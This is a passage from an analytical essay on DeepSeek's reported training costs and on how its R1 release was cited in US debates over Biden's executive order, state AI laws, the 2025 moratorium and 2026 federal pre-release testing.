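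### Chips, servers and research

Patel and colleagues did not dispute that the V3 run cost about $6 million, but they objected to calling that the cost of the model. They compared it to treating one line of a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, shared access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and used them for trading, research and serving customers. They estimated spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

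heise's *DeepSeek*, an article from a German technology news site, gives the breakdown behind the server estimate.

| Chip | Estimated number | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Older generation, bought before export rules |
| H100 | 10,000 | Standard Hopper chip, barred from sale to China |
| H800 | 10,000 | Hopper chip for China, with slower links |
| H20 | 30,000 | Later Hopper chip for China, with much less computing power |

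The $1.6 billion therefore covers 60,000 chips, 50,000 of them Hoppers. Some press reports give $1.3 billion for the servers instead. The lower figure may come from an earlier version of the same analysis or a different chip count, and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

The estimate also helps explain why the $6 million and $1.6 billion figures are so far apart. It works out to an average of about $27,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server. At that price, buying the 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster would have cost about $55 million, ten times the notional rent for the two months DeepSeek needed them. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, the cluster contained only about a fifth of the company's H800s and a thirtieth of all its chips.

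The SemiAnalysis estimate comes from outsiders, who wrote "we believe" about the number of chips and were "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware over its history. They also mention that DeepSeek had many H20s on order, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived by the time the company trained V3 and R1. DeepSeek's own job advertisements give the estimate some support, since according to Patel and colleagues they offered staff unrestricted use of tens of thousands of chips. The 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021 are less in dispute. A total in the tens of thousands seems likely, but the exact chip and dollar figures could easily be wrong by a large margin.

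Many people repeated the estimate that winter without independently confirming it, which made it look better established than it was. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited Patel when he called the $6 million figure "highly misleading" and wrote that DeepSeek had spent over $1 billion on its computing cluster. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise suggests he confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation, which includes weaker chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in writing.

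Even a good count of chips would not show how much DeepSeek spent on developing V3 and R1, since the chips had other uses and would last for years, but evidence from other companies helps. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three AI developers spent on R&D computing with what their final training runs cost. They took the spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the companies had published before selling shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. For the Chinese companies' final runs, they estimated the number of operations used to train each released model and converted it into dollars, using a range of chip rental prices and utilisation rates.

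| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released. The final runs' shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where a single family of video models accounts for much of the total. But they are low in all three companies, despite large differences in size, so DeepSeek's was probably low too. If its $5.9 million in final runs was between 9.6% and 22.6% of the total, DeepSeek spent between $26 million and $61 million on computing for research. This is probably too low for a full year, because DeepSeek released other models. As a rough upper figure, if its estimated 20,000 H100s and H800s all did nothing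 but AI research for a year, that computing would be worth $350 million at $2 an hour each.

The research behind V3 and R1 probably used tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars' worth of computing a year, not including salaries. DeepSeek had only about 150 employees, but Patel and colleagues heard that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, made the strongest case that V3 was unremarkable. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he accepted the $6 million figure and argued that a model like V3 should have cost about that much by then. He was also defending limits on chip sales to China, which many people thought DeepSeek had discredited, so he had more than one reason to play down the achievement.

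Amodei observed that AI models improve fairly smoothly as developers spend more on training them, and that developers keep finding ways to get the same result for less. An improvement that doubles efficiency, for example, lets a company train a $10 million model for $5 million. He guessed that such improvements together cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek compared with V3, nine to twelve months before V3 for "a few $10M's", so an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. But Amodei thought V3 was worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget, which doubles the expected saving. By his estimates, V3 could have cost eight times less than Sonnet and still have been on trend.

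The expected cost is C/(rᵗ × q), where C is the older model's cost, r is the factor by which costs fall each year, t is the time in years, and q is how many times less training it takes to reach the newer model's ability than the older model's. With r = 4, t = 1 and q = 2, the expected cost is C/8.

Two of these numbers are Amodei's judgement. DeepSeek rated V3 as comparable to Sonnet, which would make q equal to 1. In a 2020 paper, Amodei and colleagues put the yearly factor at only 1.68. He explained that this figure covered only better algorithms, and that progress had probably sped up since. The table shows what V3 should have cost under each assumption, one year on, if Sonnet cost $30 million (a figure chosen for illustration, because Amodei would not give an exact one).

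| Yearly fall in cost | If V3 equals Sonnet | If V3 is a factor of two behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | $7.5 million | $3.8 million |
| 1.68 times | $17.9 million | $8.9 million |

DeepSeek's $5.6 million falls between the two figures in the first row, so Amodei's conclusion holds reasonably well if costs were falling fourfold a year, but not at the older rate, under which V3 would have been up to three times cheaper than expected. His stronger claim, that V3 was on trend "at best", also requires accepting his view that V3 was worse than Sonnet.

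Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It thought DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in how efficiently it used computing power. Amodei nevertheless called V3's engineering impressive, especially its memory management and use of a mixture of experts. He considered it new that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

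R1's low price is weak evidence of what DeepSeek spent to make it, though it seemed to many people to confirm that development had been cheap. A price also includes whatever profit the seller takes. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap between R1's price and o1's to OpenAI's large margins, and Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model released a month before R1, was cheaper than R1 and got much less attention.

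### Was DeepSeek a small rival that beat costly American companies?

The two sides, then, were mostly not contradicting each other. DeepSeek had published the cost of the final training run, and the best-informed critics accepted that figure but insisted on a total. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory and another competitor, called the idea that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", as Sun and Mackenzie (2025) reported in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but hardly of DeepSeek's paper. Those who thought the final-run figure itself was a lie have produced little evidence, and Epoch AI's calculation counts against them.

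V3's final run cost somewhere between a quarter and a seventh as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, if "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $40 million. A year of ordinary progress can account for much of that difference. The claim that a small, unregulated rival beat costly American laboratories sounds most impressive when $6 million is compared with billions, but those figures don't cover the same things.

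DeepSeek looks much larger when total spending is compared, though still smaller than its American competitors. Amodei wrote that its spending as a company was "not vastly different" from theirs. This looks too strong, at least for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024 alone. That is roughly three times the estimated price of all the servers DeepSeek shared with the fund High-Flyer, which had started buying them years before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 came to about $9.7 billion. DeepSeek managed with much less money than the American leaders, but it was a well-equipped company with a rich parent, not the side project that some newspapers described.

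DeepSeek has since sought far more money. In June 2026 it raised about $7.4 billion, its first funding from outside investors, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Li (2026) in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. In October it raised another $15 billion after twice increasing its target, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* puts the second round at nearly $16 billion and lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. The company wanted the October money for training models, building computing infrastructure and hiring, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). These sums suggest that DeepSeek never expected to keep up on a few million dollars per model, though they cannot show what it spent in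 2024, since the cost of competing has risen a great deal.

The final-run figure supports a narrow objection to rules that apply only above a set training cost. A law with the $100 million threshold of California's SB 1047, about eighteen times the cost of V3's final run, would not have covered a model close to the best American ones. But this is an argument about where to set the threshold, and people who want stricter rules could also use it.

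Neither figure measures the effect of regulation on American companies. The savings that Epoch AI and Amodei identified in V3 came from engineering, such as the mixture of experts and storing less data in memory. An American developer could have adopted all of these methods under 2024 law. Evidence that legal duties made American models more expensive, or delayed them, would have to come from the American companies' own work rather than from DeepSeek's spending.

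## How the release was used against US AI rules

Opponents of American AI rules cared more that R1 was nearly as good as o1 and came from China than about DeepSeek's cost figures, which played only a small part in their argument. They used the release first against Biden's executive order, then against state laws. By 2026 they were making much the same argument against federal testing before release, but most had stopped mentioning DeepSeek and spoke only of China.

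### Biden's executive order

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, David Sacks wrote on X that DeepSeek R1 showed Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO". He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added "(Obviously not.)". Fox Business quoted the post in *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. It is the clearest early version of the argument because Sacks named both the Chinese model and the American rule. But he did not identify a requirement in the order that had slowed a company down, or a model it had delayed.

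Trump had revoked the order a week earlier, when few Americans had heard of DeepSeek, so Sacks was defending a decision after the fact. The administration had already complained of the order's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". R1 could still show that the decision was right, but only if the order had held American companies back during the fifteen months or so that it was in force. Fortune (2025) disputed the other half of the post the next day, pointing out that China did regulate AI.

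Sacks gave other explanations on Fox News on 28 January. He put the American lead at three to six months and said that American companies had become "a little bit complacent", according to the network's *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He thought they had wasted time on diversity initiatives and had not realised how close their Chinese competitors were. He also saw "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. None of these causes is a legal requirement, and any of them could help explain how a Chinese company had come so close. Sacks gave no way to tell how much the rules had contributed.

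Trump was less worried than his adviser. When a reporter asked him in February whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called it "a very good development", because AI would now cost less than people had expected. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, took this as a sign that he might put competition between companies ahead of security restrictions.

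At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He was speaking mainly to European governments, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treats the speech as a rebuke to them. Stancy (2025) reported in *'Deregulatory flavor'* that he also cautioned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI, a phrase that plainly covered China. Vance did not present R1 as proof of anything, but OpenAI and the policy analyst Adam Thierer both quoted his speech that spring while arguing from DeepSeek's success.

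### The case against state laws

With Biden's order gone, any new duties on developers would come mainly from the states. Opponents of state rules wanted Congress to preempt them by passing a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject.

Dean Ball had published an essay about DeepSeek on 28 January, within days of the release. Sacks claimed that a rule had already done damage, whereas Ball was worried about state laws, most of which did not exist yet. He argued that if Texas created a powerful AI regulator, California and New York would soon want their own, each with separate rules. He expected the states to settle the basis of American AI policy within a year unless the federal government acted. Ball thought that talk of the end of American dominance was hyperbole in January 2025, but that bad state laws might make it "a bit more realistic".

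This version of the argument does not depend on Biden's order having slowed anyone down. R1 matters here only as a sign that the United States had a capable rival and less room for mistakes. Ball was not against federal AI policy and complained that the country was failing to produce one.

OpenAI had more at stake, because state laws on advanced models would apply to it directly. On 13 March 2025 it sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. In them, OpenAI (2025) granted that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but wrote that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing."

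OpenAI then proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government through a single office, for example by letting officials test their models on secure premises. In return, participating companies would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. OpenAI cited California's SB 1047 as an example of such rules. Governor Newsom had vetoed that bill six months before, so the company was in effect asking for protection from similar bills in future. It counted 781 AI bills in the states already that year. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant this protection.

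OpenAI's most substantial point was about enforcement. A state can fine a company in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou. If a law applies to both but only the American company bears its costs, the Chinese company gains an advantage, which OpenAI called "regulatory arbitrage". This concern is sensible however long the American lead is, but it does not show how large the disadvantage would be. OpenAI wrote only that state laws "could" impose burdensome requirements.

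The same reasoning could also be used against any law that costs American companies money and that Chinese companies can ignore, including tax and labour law. In the same document, OpenAI applied it to copyright, arguing that American developers should be free to train on protected works because Chinese developers would do so whatever the law said. Whether a particular law is worth its cost depends on what it achieves and how much it costs, and DeepSeek's success is not evidence about either.

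Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the argument to Congress on 8 April 2025, at a House science subcommittee hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". In his testimony, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he said he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee how lucky the country was not to have faced an AI "Sputnik moment". He noted that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent had also released strong models since R1, all in under two months.

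Thierer doubted that export controls or industrial policy could hold China back, so he wanted the United States to move faster. His eight recommendations included a national framework that would preempt, or put a moratorium on, almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. He also wanted more skilled immigration, more energy and support for open-source AI, and he told conservatives to stop threatening large technology companies. In a February essay attached to his testimony, he called the growing patchwork of state rules perhaps the greatest policy threat to American AI innovation.

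His evidence for this was mostly historical. In the 1990s a Republican Congress and President Clinton agreed on light rules for the internet, and American companies went on to dominate it. That is a reasonable precedent, but American companies also had more venture capital and a very large home market, so the comparison can't show how much of their success came from light rules.

In other testimony to the House that year, Thierer described American developers as squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect", meaning the influence of European and Californian rules on companies based elsewhere. He warned that this pressure would undercut the effort to stay ahead of China.

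### The failed moratorium of 2025

Congress took up the idea that spring, when Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on 8 May with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. The industry had "seized on" DeepSeek's success to lobby for more favourable policies, according to *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025), a news report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

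Cruz attacked Biden's order, although Trump had revoked it more than three months earlier. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he blamed the order for inspiring state bills that required audits and risk assessments. This link to state bills gave opponents of regulation a reason to keep discussing the revoked order. According to the transcript at Tech Policy Press, Cruz said the United States had to choose between its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". He held up as a model the 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access, a much narrower measure than the one House Republicans were about to propose.

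On 11 May the House Energy and Commerce Committee published text for a large budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to the wording quoted by IAPP. This went far beyond rules on testing or reporting before release. It would also have suspended state laws such as those on discrimination by automated systems, which have little to do with how soon an American company can release its next model.

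The moratorium lost support because it was so broad. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that it would block state laws protecting children and consumers. Inside Privacy reported that she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but that the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025. Cantwell also appealed to American leadership, saying in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that a proper federal framework would speed it up.

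The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost. Still, many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators had also opposed it. PBS reported that Cruz did not mention them when he listed those who "hated the moratorium", including China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told StateScoop that the United States was in a global race with countries such as China that had coordinated national strategies. That argument had not persuaded senators to suspend every state AI law at once.

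### The December 2025 order

After the defeat in Congress, Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It opens by describing the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says its AI companies need to be free from "cumbersome regulation". The order does not mention China or DeepSeek.

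An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States on that list would lose part of their federal broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data centres or a state government's own use of AI.

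The December order singles out only one state law, Colorado's ban on discrimination by algorithms, which is not mainly about releasing frontier models. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, although he had abolished a federal reporting duty eleven months earlier. This suggests that in December the administration objected less to reporting itself than to fifty different sets of state reporting rules.

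Trump named China at the signing ceremony for his order against state AI laws. "China is unified because they have one vote and that's President Xi," he said, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025). He thought American developers needed a central source of approval too, because nobody could obtain "50 different approvals from 50 different states". ClickOrlando (2025) reported that he contrasted the US with China, where companies have one place to go for government approvals.

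In January, Sacks had claimed that China would obviously not burden its companies as Biden had burdened American ones. Trump assumed nearly the opposite, that Chinese companies did need permission, and thought they were lucky to need it from only one government. He also overstated what American states were asking for, since even SB 1047 would not have required developers to get official approval before a release.

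Sacks also spoke at the ceremony and repeated a figure that had grown through the year. He said that state legislatures had more than 1,000 AI bills, of which over 100 had passed, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. Hendrix calls the thousand-bill claim "much repeated but disputed". The number of bills is a poor measure of burden in any case, because most never become law and, as Ball had noted, many would do little. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the next month, Sacks imagined "1,200 different AI laws in the states", about ten times as many as he had said the states had passed, and worried that with so many "we could lose the AI race", according to Bove (2026) in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*.

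### Federal testing before release

In 2026 the dispute moved back to the federal government. That April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. White House officials then drafted an order under which developers could let government agencies examine their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

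Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. He called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to hinder that.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe what happened that morning. Sacks, who had already left his White House post, phoned the president and, one official said, "derailed it". He reportedly told the president that the industry worried voluntary review would become licensing in practice, slow American developers and give China the lead.

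The draft he objected to was mild. Participation was voluntary, and a clause said the order could not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it was about as modest as a government measure could be. They agreed that 90 days was a real drawback in a fast-moving industry but considered it acceptable, and warned that without an agreed process officials would get access to models through private arrangements with no stable rules.

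Sacks had some reason to worry, though, because the clause only limited how officials could read that one order. A later president or Congress could still make the same process compulsory. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged the president to require testing of advanced models.

Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells several agencies to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A developer that takes part may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model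 to "other trusted partners", companies that get early access so they can strengthen their defences. The period ends when these partners get the model, which could be some time before the public does, although news reports generally described it as 30 days before public release.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The White House had cut the maximum access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and had added the commerce secretary to the officials agencies must consult. The ban on mandatory licensing was already in the draft. The appeal to the lead over China therefore shortened the access period in a voluntary programme by up to two months but did not stop the programme.

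The White House still presented the order as a rejection of regulation. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it announced, saying this would chill free speech and innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the policy, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

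Sacks then argued against pre-approval, a stricter idea that some people were now proposing. On 8 June he told the television host Larry Kudlow that the country could lose the race to China with "an FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. He had drawn the same conclusion after R1, when he put the lead at three to six months. He accepted that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon" and that the government should act on evidence of a real problem, but he thought a "moral panic" was driving most of the demands.

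### Kimi K3 and after

In July 2026 Sacks could point to a second Chinese model like R1. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see. It was also about 40% cheaper, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within weeks.

Sacks wrote on X the next day, "This is how you lose the AI race." He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He wanted "permissionless innovation", where companies can build and sell things without asking first, along with targeted measures against particular risks.

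Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* suggests the post may be a reply to Anthropic. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing power to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. Sacks did not name Anthropic in the passages Axios quotes, but he blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture" in a statement to Axios, meaning companies that try to shape rules for their own benefit. The accusation deserves some weight, since a large developer can afford expensive tests more easily than a small one. Opponents of regulation have interests too, and Axios describes Sacks as an AI investor.

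K3 was good evidence that Chinese developers remained close behind, but it supported Sacks's case less than the headline suggests. Trump had revoked Biden's order eighteen months earlier, the new federal testing scheme was voluntary, and Anthropic's blocking power was only a proposal, so the rules Sacks was warning about could not have helped K3 catch up.

By September the US lead over China had become a standard reply to calls for slower AI development. Asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, Trump said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, though he also favoured "guardrails". On the same day, 13 September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety. He too supported some safeguards, but warned that losing the edge to China would be a "national security threat".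 Both remarks appear in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays American and British reporting.

Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a prominent supporter of slowing AI development, accepted part of the reasoning. He called for a slowdown that month, but only as far as democratic countries could manage it without giving up their companies' lead.

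| Date | Speaker or text | What they opposed | Whom they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Sacks | Biden's order | DeepSeek and China |
| 28 January 2025 | Ball | A patchwork of state laws | DeepSeek and China |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance | "Excessive" regulation, mainly in Europe | "Hostile foreign adversaries" |
| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI | State rules on frontier models | DeepSeek and China |
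| 8 April 2025 | Thierer | State and local AI bills | DeepSeek and China |
| July 2025 | Castro | The Senate's removal of the moratorium | China |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | State AI laws | "Adversaries" |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump, at the signing | Separate approvals from 50 states | China |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump | Voluntary testing, up to 90 days | China |
| 8 June 2026 | Sacks | An "FDA for AI" | China |
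| July 2026 | Sacks | Federal pre-approval | Kimi K3 |
| 13 September 2026 | Trump and Johnson | Slowing down or regulating AI | China |

DeepSeek's name appears often in statements from early 2025 but not in the later ones. R1 had made it believable that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models, and once politicians took that for granted, they no longer needed the example. The rules they opposed also changed, from a reporting duty that had applied to developers to pre-approval, which nobody had yet enacted. Opponents of pre-approval therefore had to show that it would do harm, rather than that it already had.

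### The argument in its strongest form

None of these people set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their statements, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules on AI developers held American companies back.
2. Chinese companies faced no rules like them.
3. The US lead is so short that any delay could lose it.

Therefore, the United States should reject pre-deployment requirements.

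Sacks stated the first two premises in his January 2025 post and expressed the third in his remark that "every month counts." A supporter can improve on his version of the argument in several ways.

The first premise is easier to defend if it also covers future rules. Even if Biden's order did little harm, a patchwork of state laws or a federal approval process might do a lot, which was Ball's concern. The argument would then depend on a forecast, and the record of American companies under Biden's order would be useful but not conclusive evidence.

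OpenAI's point about enforcement supports the second premise. Even if China regulates its developers, it does so for its own purposes, and American officials cannot decide what those rules require or stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. If an American developer has to hold back a dangerous model for six months, and a Chinese company publishes one with the same abilities in the meantime, the public faces the danger anyway and the American company loses its lead. On this view, a pre-deployment requirement could fail even by the standards of people who care mainly about safety.

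The conclusion also depends on a premise that the speakers usually left unstated, that losing the lead would be worse than whatever harm the rules might prevent. Thierer defended it by arguing that whoever leads in AI will spread its values along with its products. He gave the example of R1, which refuses to discuss subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Johnson's warning about national security also supports this premise. Someone could accept all three numbered premises and still want testing if they thought an untested model might cause a catastrophe whichever country built it.

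The argument's strength also depends on the requirement it targets. It is strongest against pre-approval, which can delay a release indefinitely, and weakest against a duty to report test results that a company already has. Biden's order had imposed a reporting duty of this kind, the only rule in the dispute that Sacks could accuse of having already hamstrung American developers.

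## Whether US rules had slowed American labs

Biden's order is the easiest rule to check because it lists what developers had to do, and the Commerce Department estimated how many hours that would take. Bills that never became law could also have slowed American companies if developers changed their plans for fear the bills would pass, but that is much harder to measure.

### What developers had to do under Biden's order

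Executive Order 14110 covered "dual-use foundation models", which its text in the Federal Register defines as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to be. The examples are helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model. Such abilities are hard to predict before training, and for the time being the duty to report depended on compute, with a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

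The Commerce Department put the duty into practice on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. The duty therefore operated for just under a year before Trump revoked the order. In a review of the order's first year, the department said companies had reported the results of safety tests, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters.

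In September 2024 the department proposed making this routine. Under the draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the department every three months if it was training a model above the threshold, or planned to within six months. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clear up remaining points. The company would not have to stop training or postpone a release at any stage. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

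The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. It thought that at most 15 companies were over the thresholds, which comes to 333 hours each, or about a fifth of a full-time employee's year. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, replied that this "vastly underestimates" the work, and asked for less frequent reports and 60 days to answer questions. The objection was reasonable, since detailed questions about security and testing take engineers' and lawyers' time. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need only about two full-time employees.

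Companies may have worried more about leaks than about the hours involved. The department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, though the law already required officials to keep it confidential.

Most of the order concerned the government itself. In *AI's Emerging Paradox*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rinehart (2025) counts about 150 requirements for agencies to publish frameworks, carry out studies and write rules. Biden meant some provisions to help developers, such as faster visas for foreign AI experts and a pilot programme to give researchers computing power and data. Rinehart adds that federal agencies had issued more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and that many would probably survive the revocation. If those documents had slowed American companies, revoking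 the order did little to change that.

The Trump administration later partly returned to Biden's approach. Some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service, and CIO Dive called the new order a "striking about-face" on AI security. Participation is voluntary this time, so the two orders are not equivalent. But the administration evidently came to think the government needed to know something about powerful models before their release.

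### Whether any American model had crossed the threshold

As far as outsiders can tell, no American company had released a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that February, as the first. The Commerce Department had written in September 2024 that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4, from March 2023, as the first model above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that threshold.

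These are estimates, because companies often keep their training compute secret (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025) and Epoch AI can count only publicly known models.

xAI had probably passed the threshold before the order ended, though it had not yet released the model. Early in January 2025 Musk announced that xAI had finished pretraining Grok 3, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Shilov inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus, its cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Tennessee. At the peak speed that Epoch AI assumed for the closely related H800, those chips could together perform 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If xAI ran them at 23% of that peak, as DeepSeek did with its own chips, they would have reached 10²⁶ operations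 in about five weeks.

Colossus was also large enough to fall under the order's separate duty to report computing clusters, which began at 10²⁰ operations a second. xAI is a useful case because the order very probably covered both its cluster and its model. Fortune (2024) reported Musk's claim that xAI built Colossus in 122 days. The company called it the most powerful AI training system in the world, trained Grok 3 on it, and released the model within about two months of finishing pretraining. It is hard to see how sending a quarterly email would have delayed this work, though xAI might conceivably have moved faster without the order.

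Progress across the industry did not visibly slow either. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 in December, a gain of six points in about three months with the order in force. Over the next four months, most of them after Trump revoked the order, the best score rose another 4.4 points, to 147.1 for OpenAI's o3. There are too few models here to measure the effect of a rule, and the new reasoning method explains much of the jump in 2024. But if the order had greatly slowed the labs, progress would probably have sped up after the revocation.

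### An American R1 under the same rules

V3, the base of R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the order's general threshold, so an American company that built the same model would not have had to report it to the government. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for R1's extra training raises the total only to 3.9 × 10²⁴.

DeepSeek's hardware would also have fallen below the threshold for clusters, since its 2,048 chips could perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 3% of the threshold. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, the chips would have had to run for about four and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

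A model the size of R1 would not have triggered the order's reporting requirement, so the order cannot explain why no American company published one first. A company like OpenAI might still have been answering the government's questions about its larger projects.

The same comparison is awkward for supporters of regulation, because R1 came close to the best American model of its time, yet most laws that define powerful models by compute would not have covered it. The table applies several of these laws to V3, using thresholds collected in *Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the New York firm Cravath.

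| Rule | Status | Threshold | Would it cover a model like V3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Revoked on the day R1 came out | 10²⁶ operations | No |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No |
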